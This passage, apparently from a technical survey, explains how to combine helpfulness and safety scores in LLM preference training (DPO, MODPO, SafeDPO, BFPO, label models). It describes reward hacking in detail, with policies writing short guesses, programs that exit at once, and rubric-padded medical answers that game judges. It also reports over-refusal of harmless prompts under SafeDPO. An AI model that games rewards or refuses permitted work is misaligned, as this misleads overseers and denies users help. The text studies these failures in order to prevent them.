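A good fit can also become outdated during training. Suppose the policy stops writing the working steps and starts writing a vaguer overview, D, with a helpfulness score of 1.0 and a safety probability of 0.98. C beats D only if $w$ is below 18.75. Values of 10 and 20 both satisfied the original judgments, but with $w=20$ the policy would now move from the useful overview, C, towards the vague one. None of the original comparisons involved two careful answers that differed mainly in usefulness, so they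 could not rule out $w=20$.

The held-out comparisons would not reveal the problem either, because they contain the same kinds of response as the comparisons used for fitting. The developer has to sample pairs from the current policy, ask people to compare them, and refit if the accuracy has dropped. Refitting a few weights takes minutes, so most of the work is collecting new judgments. The most useful pairs to send to annotators are those whose order depends on which plausible weights are used, such as C and D.

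## Turning several scores into preference labels

The scorers can also label preferences in place of annotators. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, uses the scores to pick the better of two, and saves both as a preference pair. The developer can then train the policy or a new reward model on the saved pairs without running the scorers again.

DPO is the usual way to train a policy on such pairs. It starts from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two responses, so any policy $\pi_\theta$ implies a reward gap between them:

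$$g_\theta=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(g_\theta)$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy in place of a reward model.

### Four ways to label a pair

The next table shows the preferred response in each pair from the keyless-entry example under four constructions. Ranking by combined score appears twice, once with the z-scores of all three scorers and once with the helpfulness score plus the safety log-odds.

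| Construction | A and C | B and C | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by sum of z-scores | C | C | A |
| Rank by helpfulness plus safety log-odds | C | C | B |
| Keep only pairs on which all scorers agree | none | none | none |
| One label per property: helpfulness | A | C | A |
| One label per property: safety | C | B | B |
| Soft label from helpfulness plus safety log-odds | C, 95% | C, 75% | B, 86% |

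The protective overview, C, scores highest under both sums, but the lowest-scoring response differs. If the developer keeps only the best and worst responses, the z-score sum pairs the overview with the flat refusal, so the working steps never appear in the data. The other sum pairs the overview with the working steps, so the policy learns nothing about the refusal.

Keeping only unanimous pairs gives reliable labels, because any positive weighting of the scores would produce the same ones. But no response in the example beats another on all three scores, so the rule discards every pair, including the conflicts the policy was supposed to learn to resolve. The pairs it keeps come mostly from prompts where the scores don't conflict.

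Using one label per property preserves the disagreement, but pooling the helpfulness and safety labels in one DPO dataset doesn't resolve it. Every pair in the example then appears once in each direction, and the loss is lowest at $g_\theta=0$, where the policy is the same as the reference model. Giving the safety labels more weight makes training favour the refusal, and giving them less makes it favour the working steps. No weighting ranks the overview first, because a label records its large safety lead over A in the same way as B's tiny lead over it.

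A soft label keeps the size of the gap. If the label says that $y_w$ is better with probability $p$, the loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(g_\theta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-g_\theta)$$

and it is lowest at $g_\theta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the policy aims for the same gap as the combined reward. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Another remedy is to choose a target for the gap and minimize the squared distance from it. Identity preference optimization (IPO) does this with the same target for every pair, which, as *Suan* (2026) notes, stops the gap from growing without limit and reduces overfitting.

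### Choosing which pairs to keep

Developers now often pair responses by score and then filter the pairs. For the models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the judge gpt-oss-120b scored several responses to each prompt, and the developers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the better response scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points. Safety pairs needed only a score above 3 and a lead of at least 1 point. The developers also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the policy from learning a preference for length.

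A preference pair can use responses other than the best and worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picks seven responses per prompt: those with the highest and lowest rewards, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. It then trains a separate policy on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) finds that public datasets often contain pairs with a small reward gap or a higher reward for the rejected response, and that both kinds harm training. Filtering on such signals consistently improved results. But with several scorers, a small gap may mean that two large differences nearly cancelled. In the running example, the z-score sums put C ahead of A by 0.69 and A ahead of B by 2.52. A filter that requires a gap of at least 1 would drop the first pair and keep the second, so the only remaining label about the working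 steps would favour them.

According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), many safety datasets reward refusals that the model being trained would rarely write by itself, which can teach it a shortcut instead of careful behaviour. The paper's method, NEST, uses a reward model and a cost model to build DPO pairs, and favours chosen responses that the model being trained would naturally give. Its safety requirement has a small tolerance for prompts where no sampled response is clearly safe.

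### Scorers that judge the same thing

If several scorers judge the same property, a developer can estimate how far to trust each one without knowing any of the correct labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for errors in patient records. Their method alternates between estimating each observer's error rates from the current best guess at the true answers and using those rates to improve the guess. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, applied the idea to training data. They used short programs that vote +1 or −1 or abstain, and estimated the programs' accuracies by finding the values that make the observed votes most likely.

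Agreement reveals accuracy if the sources make their errors independently once the true label is fixed. Suppose both labels are equally common and source $i$ is right with probability $\alpha_i$ whichever label is true. Let $a_i=2\alpha_i-1$. Two sources then agree with probability $(1+a_ia_j)/2$. With three sources, the three agreement rates give $a_1a_2$, $a_1a_3$ and $a_2a_3$, and

$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3}}$$

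For example, if source 1 agrees with each of the others 66% of the time and they agree with each other 58% of the time, the products are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. Source 1 is therefore right 90% of the time and the others 70%. (The signs are ambiguous, so we have to assume that most sources do better than guessing.)

Each vote then gets a weight of $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. The 90% source has a weight of 2.20 and each 70% source 0.85, so it outvotes the other two by 2.20 to 1.69. The probability that it is right is

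$$\frac{0.9\times0.3\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3\times0.3+0.1\times0.7\times0.7}\approx 0.62$$

Three such sources together would outvote it. Ratner and colleagues train on a probability like 0.62 directly instead of rounding it up to 1. Their loss averages over both possible labels, as the soft-label loss above does.

Shared errors can ruin the estimates. If the two weaker sources are copies of the same model, they agree 100% of the time, and the formula gives them an accuracy of 100% and the source that is actually right 90% of the time an accuracy of only 66%. Ratner and colleagues' model includes such dependencies when users declare that two sources are similar or that one corrects the other. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) later built the approach into a system called *Snorkel*.

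Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used a label model to combine 33 reward models and language-model judges to pick a correct answer from many samples, mostly in mathematics and reasoning. Weights fitted to all the ground-truth labels beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but fitting them to 1% of the labels lowered accuracy by 20.1% on average. Their method, Weaver, turns each score into a yes-or-no vote, discards the weakest scorers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. It still uses about 1% of the labels to estimate how often answers are correct. The paper reports a 17.1% improvement over plain averaging, which is more than the fitted weights gained, so the two figures probably come from different set-ups. *FUSE* (2026) aims to combine such scorers without any labelled data.

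An answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, so disagreement between those scorers can be treated as error, but helpfulness and safety scorers can disagree when both are right. Suppose the helpfulness model and the rubric score the same response higher in 80% of pairs, and each agrees with the safety classifier in 45%. The same formula puts the first two at 89% accuracy and the classifier at 44%, slightly worse than guessing. The classifier therefore gets a negative weight, so a response counts as slightly better because the classifier rates it less safe. A developer can avoid this by pooling several safety classifiers with one label model and several helpfulness scorers with another, then choosing separately how to trade off the two results.

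### A margin for the other scores

Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), trade properties off within the DPO loss. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), trains a reward model $r_s$ on the safety labels and then trains the policy on the helpfulness pairs. Suppose the aim is a weighted sum with weights $w_h$ and $w_s$. If two responses differ by $\Delta_h$ in helpfulness and $\Delta_s$ in safety, the best policy has $g_\theta=w_h\Delta_h+w_s\Delta_s$. Solving for $\Delta_h$ and putting it in the Bradley–Terry loss gives

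$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{g_\theta}{w_h}-\frac{w_s}{w_h}\big[r_s(x,y_w)-r_s(x,y_l)\big]\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the more helpful response. The second term is the *margin*. If the more helpful response is also safer, the policy has to favour it by more than the helpfulness label alone would require. If it is less safe, the policy can favour it less or even prefer the other response.

In the running example, A beats C in about 82% of helpfulness comparisons, but A's safety log-odds are 4.39 lower. With equal weights, the loss is lowest at $g_\theta=-1.45$. Training therefore makes the overview (C) more likely relative to the working steps (A), although most of the labels favor A. Reinforcement learning on the same weighted sum would push toward the same gap.

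This result depends on the 18% of labels that favour C. If a helpfulness model labels the pair by always picking the response it scores higher, every label favours A, and the loss keeps falling as A becomes more likely. The push towards A is very weak at first, because the loss for that pair starts at 0.012, but no label counteracts it. A developer who replaces people with a scorer should therefore give MODPO soft labels, or draw each label at random with the predicted probability.

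Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples with separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, treating two existing reward models as ground truth and using no human evaluators. Across a range of weights, MODPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. It was generally better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, perhaps because models trained with reinforcement learning easily learn to refuse. MODPO also consistently beat DPO on the pooled, weighted labels. They suggest DPO did worse because it is harder to learn from two noisy sets of labels at once. The loss of gap sizes described above may be another reason.

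### Reordering pairs by safety

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use only yes-or-no safety labels. They start from the rule that an unsafe response should have zero probability, which is equivalent to giving it a reward of minus infinity. Any safe response then beats any unsafe one, so they can enforce the rule by editing the helpfulness pairs:

- if the preferred response is safe, keep the pair;
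- if the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them;
- if both are unsafe, discard the pair.

In the running example, this swaps both pairs that contain the working steps and keeps the overview ahead of the refusal. The resulting order is C, B, A, and all three pairs remain. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the loss also subtracts a constant from $g_\theta$, so the policy has to separate the two responses further. This doesn't change the best policy, because the ideal gap for those pairs is already infinite. *BSO* (2026) describes the constant as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective.

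Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs and compared it with several alternatives on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts, some with alarming wording, and 200 unsafe ones. GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

| Training | Over-refusal on harmless prompts (%) | Safe answers to unsafe prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0 | 14.5 |
| DPO, keeping only pairs with a safe preferred response | 0.4 | 26.5 |
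| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4 | 81.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100 |

Discarding the conflicting pairs barely helped, while swapping them removed all the unsafe answers. The added constant can't explain much of that difference, because SafeDPO was already very safe without it on the main benchmark. The drawback was over-refusal, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the strictness of the rule. False alarms also do more damage with swapping than with filtering. If a classifier wrongly flags a good answer, filtering loses one pair, but swapping trains the policy to prefer the refusal.

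Automatic scoring missed part of that loss in helpfulness. It put the SafeDPO model above the model it started from, but five human annotators gave SafeDPO a helpfulness score of 0.499 and the starting model 0.868. Safe RLHF scored about the same as SafeDPO, at 0.497. The annotators judged helpfulness by different criteria from those used for the training data, so a developer who labels pairs with a helpfulness model should check which responses to dangerous prompts it scores as helpful.

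Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO), give each pair a target gap instead of only a direction. The target depends on whether the more helpful response, $y_h$, and the less helpful one, $y_l$, are safe:

$$t=\tfrac32\,\mathrm{safe}(y_h)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{safe}(y_l)-\alpha,\qquad \alpha=\tfrac12$$

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
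|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

The loss is the squared distance between the policy's gap and this target, up to a scaling factor. Unlike SafeDPO, BFPO uses pairs in which both responses are unsafe, and it prefers the less helpful one because detailed harmful instructions do more damage. This preference requires the shift $\alpha$. The researchers tested the method on four abstract responses, two of them unsafe. With $\alpha=0$, the targets for all pairs of these responses would rank the more helpful unsafe response above the less helpful one.

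They then trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. They measured its helpfulness with AlpacaEval and used a classifier to judge the safety of its responses to harmful prompts.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness pairs only | 10.99 | 62.94 |
| DPO, safety pairs only | 4.34 | 96.91 |
| DPO, both pooled | 14.71 | 39.71 |
| IPO, both pooled | 13.15 | 89.76 |
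| Reinforcement learning on a public reward model | 10.83 | 64.88 |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 95.24 |

Training with DPO on the pooled data produced the least safe model, but IPO with the same labels came close to BFPO. Most of the improvement over pooled DPO may therefore come from the squared loss rather than the new targets. With neither the shift nor equal shares of safety and helpfulness data in each batch, BFPO scored 88.76% on safety, slightly below IPO, though it was more helpful at 15.59. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the scores from its reward model, ArmoRM, were too close together to guide training.

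Their other experiment needed no human labels. The chat model Zephyr wrote two responses to each of 9,000 harmful prompts, a safety classifier labelled each response safe or harmful, and a separate preference model ranked the responses by helpfulness. Training on the 1,500 prompts that had produced harmful responses raised the share of safe responses from 62.94% to 88.79%, compared with 74.39% for DPO. But the same classifier labelled the training data and evaluated the results, so some of the gain may reflect its errors.

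Other methods relabel using a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *BSO* describes one method that ranks responses by reward minus a multiple of cost, and another that calculates the best multiplier, then creates new pairs from the combined score. With these labels, a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small risk, which SafeDPO never allows.

### Saved labels and live rewards

Training on saved pairs takes less compute than reinforcement learning. On the safety task, Zhou and colleagues needed 4.0 GPU hours to train one model with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. On a question-answering task, the figures were 9.4 and 34.0. The developer can also inspect the labels before training, such as by counting how many pairs a safety rule swapped and reading a sample of them. If the content policy changes, the developer may only need to reorder the stored responses, as with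 OpenAI's synthetic comparisons.

The drawback is that the data contain only the responses sampled at the start. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that the DPO loss has no direct way to make a high-reward response more likely if the comparisons don't include any like it. If the developer samples only the working steps and the flat refusal for the car question, the best available label marks the refusal as preferred, and that pair doesn't teach the policy to write the overview.

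Sampling more responses helps. If the starting model writes something like the overview 5% of the time, the chance of getting at least one such response is 19% with four samples and 56% with sixteen. GRPO has the same 56% chance with its first group of sixteen, but it samples again each time it returns to the prompt, and once a response like the overview appears, training can make such responses more common. A developer who uses saved pairs can get some of this benefit by sampling and scoring new responses from the latest policy between training rounds.

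A developer can also train a new scorer on the stored results and use it to score responses that weren't in the original data. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model on Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for scoring by up to 99.97%. A scorer that small would be practical to run during reinforcement learning, though, like any reward model, it may lose accuracy as the policy changes.

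## How training exploits a combined reward

A combined reward can lead to reward hacking in two ways. Sometimes a scorer is wrong about certain responses, and the policy learns to write those. In other cases every scorer is right about what it measures, but the combined reward is as high for something easy as for something difficult, so the policy learns the easy thing. A more accurate scorer helps only in the first case, and in the second the developer has to change the rule that combines the scores.

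### Two sound rewards, one of them easier to earn

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that a combining rule can cause this failure by itself. Their model has a single prompt and two yes-or-no rewards. The *primary* reward $R_P$ is for what the developer mainly wants, such as a correct answer, and the *auxiliary* reward $R_A$ is for an extra, such as a short one. The combined reward is $f(R_P,R_A)$. The policy chooses between a useless response that earns neither reward, a shortcut that always earns the auxiliary reward, and a serious attempt at the task:

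| Rewards earned | Combined reward | Probability, shortcut | Probability, serious attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $f(1,1)$ | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Primary only | $f(1,0)$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ |
| Auxiliary only | $f(0,1)$ | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Neither | $f(0,0)$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

Here $\eta$ is the chance that a response earns both rewards at once, and $\rho$ is the chance that a serious attempt succeeds when it doesn't earn both. A *symmetric* rule treats the rewards alike, so $f(1,0)=f(0,1)$. Subtracting the two average rewards then gives the shortcut's lead:

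$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big)$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the shortcut's lead is 0.09 times the value of earning one reward instead of none. If $f$ is the plain sum, the shortcut averages 1.10 points and the serious attempt 1.01. Switching to the shortcut therefore raises the policy's average reward by 0.09 points but lowers its accuracy from 91% to 10%.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update drives the probability of the shortcut to 1 from any starting policy, as long as $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. The rule must pay more for one reward than for none, and at least as much for both as for one. The proof has three steps:

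1. Raising one response's reward never lowers its own GRPO advantage.
2. The shortcut and the serious attempt are equally likely to earn both rewards. Otherwise the shortcut always earns one, while the attempt does so only with probability $\rho$. The shortcut's average advantage is therefore higher.
3. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the useless response has a negative average advantage and dies out. The shortcut then has a positive average advantage and the serious attempt a negative one, until only the shortcut is left.

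A shortcut can take over late in training. In one calculation, the policy started with 45% serious attempts, 5% shortcuts and 50% useless responses. Serious attempts became more common at first because they easily outscored the useless responses, but after 10,235 updates the policy took the shortcut 99% of the time.

The most important assumption is that both kinds of response have the same chance $\eta$ of earning both rewards. If the serious attempt earned both rewards 20% of the time instead of 10%, it would average 1.12 points and beat the shortcut. The proof also uses the average update, without sampling noise or a KL penalty, and only describes where training ends up. For some values of $\eta$ and $\rho$, reaching that point takes a million updates, far more than a real run has.

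The result also isn't always reward hacking, because a developer who values the two rewards equally should prefer the shortcut, which earns more in total. If the rewards' true values are $w_P$ and $w_A$, the serious attempt is better only when $\rho w_P>w_A$.

### Short wrong answers and programs that exit at once

Li and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics problems with one of two auxiliary rewards, one for answers under 200 tokens and the other for negative final answers. Only about 5% of the correct answers are negative, so the second reward imitates a faulty grader. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

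| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 | Negative answers: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

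When the reward was a plain sum that included the brevity reward, the policy stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess. It scored lower than a policy trained on correctness alone, but still higher than the untrained model, probably because the 512-token limit cut off many of the untrained model's answers.

In programming, the auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs do, or under 3 milliseconds, which none do. Training on correctness alone gave a pass@4 of 0.593. Adding the 60-millisecond reward lowered it to 0.350, and adding the 3-millisecond reward instead lowered it to 0.108, as the policy wrote programs that exit immediately without solving the problem.

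The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, which gives no credit for the auxiliary reward alone, but the minimum also failed. For yes-or-no scores, the minimum equals the product, so a correct but long solution gets zero and a lucky short guess scores higher than careful reasoning. MO-GRPO, which standardizes each reward separately, also collapsed in these tests. A weak KL penalty did not prevent the collapse, and a strong one kept the model from learning.

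The policy may not recover even after the developer removes the auxiliary reward. In another run, Li and colleagues required at least half of the answers to be short and enforced this with a Lagrange multiplier. Once the policy met the requirement, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The final policy still wrote 9-token answers with a pass@4 of 0.222, probably because its groups no longer contained any long solutions to reinforce.

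Lowering the auxiliary reward's weight is unreliable because GRPO cancels the weight when the answers in a group differ only on that reward, as with the length weight described earlier. If all eight answers are wrong and two are short, the short ones get an advantage of +1.73 whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept Qwen3-4B from giving only negative answers, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B collapsed at every weight the researchers tried, and lower auxiliary weights only delayed the collapse.

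### Paying for the extra only when the main goal is met

Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), the method Li and colleagues propose, makes one reward the *anchor* and credits the other only when a response earns the anchor. With correctness as the anchor, the reward is

$$R_{\text{TAG}}=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda},\qquad \lambda>0$$

At $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. Unlike the minimum, this still rewards a correct solution that is too long. In the two-reward model, training with TAG always ends with the serious attempt if $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ is below 1. On Qwen3-4B, TAG shortened answers by 44% compared with training on correctness alone and lowered pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581. The choice of $\lambda$ mattered little in tests on Qwen3-1.7B, where accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% over a sixteenfold range of $\lambda$,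 compared with 31% for correctness alone.

A developer who doesn't know which reward to trust can let a test choose the anchor:

1. Train a copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps.
2. Let each copy write responses, and measure its KL divergence per token from the starting model on that text.
3. Make the reward with the smallest divergence the anchor, and restart training from the original model.

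The test assumes that a shortcut often consists of text the starting model would almost never write, so learning it moves the policy far from that model. In the mathematics and programming experiments, the copies trained on an auxiliary reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so the test always selected correctness. Measuring the divergence on the starting model's text doesn't work as well, because that text rarely contains the shortcut.

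A small divergence doesn't prove that a reward is good, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If almost every response already earns the reward, training on that reward alone will barely change the policy, even if the reward is unimportant.

### From brevity to safety

The experiments used artificial auxiliary rewards, and correctness was clearly the main goal in each. Helpfulness and safety differ from this setup in ways that change the prediction.

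On a harmless question, a good answer usually earns both rewards, while a refusal earns only the safety reward. If each reward is worth one point and the answer earns both 90% of the time, answering averages at least 1.8 points, compared with 1 for refusing. The assumption of equal chances is wrong here in a way that helps the developer, so adding the two rewards should not by itself teach the policy to refuse.

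The keyless-entry question is closer to the model. Suppose the working steps earn only the helpfulness reward, 90% of the time, and a refusal always earns the safety reward. The working steps then average 0.9 points and the refusal 1, so training favours refusing, which some developers would want. A protective overview that earned both rewards more than half the time would average more than 1 point, but the policy has to write it often enough for training to reinforce it. In the brevity experiment, the untrained Qwen3-4B wrote short correct answers only 0.3% of the time, and training on the sum settled on guesses.

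TAG requires the developer to decide which reward comes first. If the working steps and the overview both count as helpful, the rewards at $\lambda=1$ are:

| Anchor | A: working steps | B: flat refusal | C: overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The overview ranks first either way, but theft instructions rank above a refusal when helpfulness is the anchor. The automatic test can't determine which anchor to use, because it favours whatever behaviour is already common in the starting model. TAG also can't protect against errors in the anchor. If the anchor is a safety classifier, a policy that learns to exploit its errors can earn every other reward as well.

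### Moving the weights during training

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) study the same failure with rewards for accuracy, correct formatting and length. Under equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format can have the same total and therefore the same advantage, like the captions in Ye's study. In one run, the average total rose from 1.45 to 1.97 between steps 35 and 40 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because the policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

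Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training goes on. For each of $K$ rewards, it tracks the mean $\mu_i$, the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the mean, $\Delta_i$. With $\bar\mu$ as the average of the means and $\mathrm{softplus}(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, the weights are

$$S_i=\mathrm{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big),\quad V_i=1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i},\quad P_i=\mathrm{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)$$

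$$w_i=K\,\frac{S_iV_iP_i}{\sum_j S_jV_jP_j}$$

$S_i$ is large when reward $i$ lags behind the others, $V_i$ when it varies a lot, and $P_i$ when it has stalled or is falling. A tiny constant prevents division by zero in $V_i$. Suppose 20% of answers are correct, 95% meet the format rule, 95% meet the length rule, and these rates are steady. The default settings of $k_s=k_p=5$ and $\lambda=1$ then give accuracy a weight of 2.78, and format and length 0.11 each.

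The next table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed, accuracy counts double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP scored higher than equal weights on accuracy but lower on format and length. Equal weights had the higher average across the three scores (75.4 against 66.8), so a developer who looked only at that average would choose the less accurate model.

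Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions with citations. With AMRP instead of equal weights, Llama-3.1-8B's correctness rose from 37.4 to 65.7 and its citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. Most of the gain in correctness came from one of the two datasets. On general chat, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise together, the gain was only about half a point for each model. The reward model used in training also graded the chat answers, so the gain is weak evidence that they improved.

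These results seem to conflict with Li's finding that lower auxiliary weights only delay a collapse. Li tested fixed weights, while AMRP raises the weight on accuracy when accuracy falls. But AMRP still adds the rewards, so GRPO cancels its weights in the same way whenever every answer in a group is wrong. Yuan's mathematics runs made one pass through 10,000 problems, so they may have ended before a delayed collapse. Neither team tested the other's method. TAG has stronger theoretical support if one reward is clearly the main one, but AMRP can also be used when there is no main reward.

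AMRP has another problem with safety, which Yuan and colleagues leave for future work. Safety scores are usually high because violations are rare, and AMRP gives high scores less weight. If 97% of responses are safe and helpfulness averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, safety gets a weight of 0.38 and helpfulness 1.62. The safety weight rises again if violations become more common, but by then the policy is already less safe. Yuan's method lets a developer multiply each weight by a fixed preference, which could offset this.

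### Higher rubric scores and worse medical answers

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, both failures seem to occur together. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the usual weighted sum of rubric criteria. They then measured *coverage*, the score on the detailed criteria written for each HealthBench question, and *appropriateness*, the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. One such criterion might be whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

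| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the weighted sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Limiting responses to half the length barely improved appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the lower scores.

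The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Mentioning a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer that left out the key advice but mentioned one more medical term from the checklist would therefore score higher.

The paper's all-or-nothing rule for groups of criteria reduces this incentive. To make a *protocol-level rubric*, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. It rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, for example that the response must not delay urgent care. The judge then passes or fails each group as a whole. In a group of four criteria, if a response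 independently meets each of the other three half the time, meeting the fourth earns an average of an eighth of the group's weight.

Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, so the combining rule accounts for about a third of the loss. Some of the rest probably comes from what the criteria leave out, since none forbids burying the decision in unrequested advice. Protocol-level rubrics still give the model an incentive to add material, because the groups' scores are summed. The model trained with them gave answers about three times as long as the untrained model's.

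The training judge may also have become less reliable. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same model family passed the untrained model's answer while a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did not. After training with the weighted sum, this happened on nearly half of the criteria.

The effect depends on the subject. Appropriateness also fell in science and dialogue, though less than in medicine, and it rose in creative writing.

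### Why other training runs tolerate wrong rewards

Plesner and colleagues compared training judges, partly on the same medical benchmark, and their results are more reassuring. Qwen3-8B trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, as the judge scored on average within 1 point of Qwen3-8B trained with the best judge, and achieved 95% of the possible improvement. Grading with Gemma cost about 99% less than grading with the three leading models that evaluated the results.

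Judges that agreed more often with those leading models were not always better for training. GPT oss 20B agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, yet Qwen3-8B scored 0.37 after training with GPT oss and 0.46 after training with Grok. Very inaccurate judges, however, lowered scores. Training with LFM2 24B, whose F1 score was only 0.54, left the 1.7-billion-parameter model well below its untrained score.

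The two studies differ most in how they tested the trained models. Plesner's team used better judges for evaluation than for training, but on the same kind of criteria. On such criteria, the model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also improved, from 26.6 to 32.1. Its answers got worse only on criteria that the training reward did not include. Plesner's results therefore show that a cheap judge can apply a rubric well enough for training, but not that the rubric rewards good medical advice.

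The kind of grading error matters too. In earlier work on programming, Plesner and colleagues reversed up to 20% of the test results at random, and performance stayed within about 1 point. If a grader gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time regardless of the response, a good response passes 80% of the time and a bad one 20%. That gap is smaller than with a perfect grader, but good responses still score higher on average. If a grader instead passes every response that contains a certain phrase, the policy can learn to include the phrase, and collecting more samples won't help. Plesner's team did not test for biases that a policy could exploit in this way.

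### What to log during training

The combined reward rises in all of these failures, so it can't reveal them. A developer should record the average of each score separately, before any rescaling or weighting. In Yuan's run, this would have shown accuracy falling within five steps.

Averages can still hide which scores occur together. If half the responses are helpful and half are safe, the policy might be writing good answers half the time or alternating between dangerous answers and refusals. The developer can distinguish these cases by counting how many responses are helpful and safe, only helpful, only safe, or neither. Yuan and colleagues did this for mathematics by tracking the share of answers that were wrong but met the format and length rules. The developer should also separate risky prompts from harmless ones and track response length, which fell to 9 tokens in Li's runs and rose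 fourfold in the medical run.

A held-out grader should check criteria that the training reward doesn't include. Using a different model with the same criteria isn't enough, since the rise in coverage and the fall in appropriateness both showed up in scores from the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The checks have to be frequent, because when the researchers repeated the medical runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. If the developer uses the held-out grader to choose weights or decide when to stop, the final evaluation needs a different grader.

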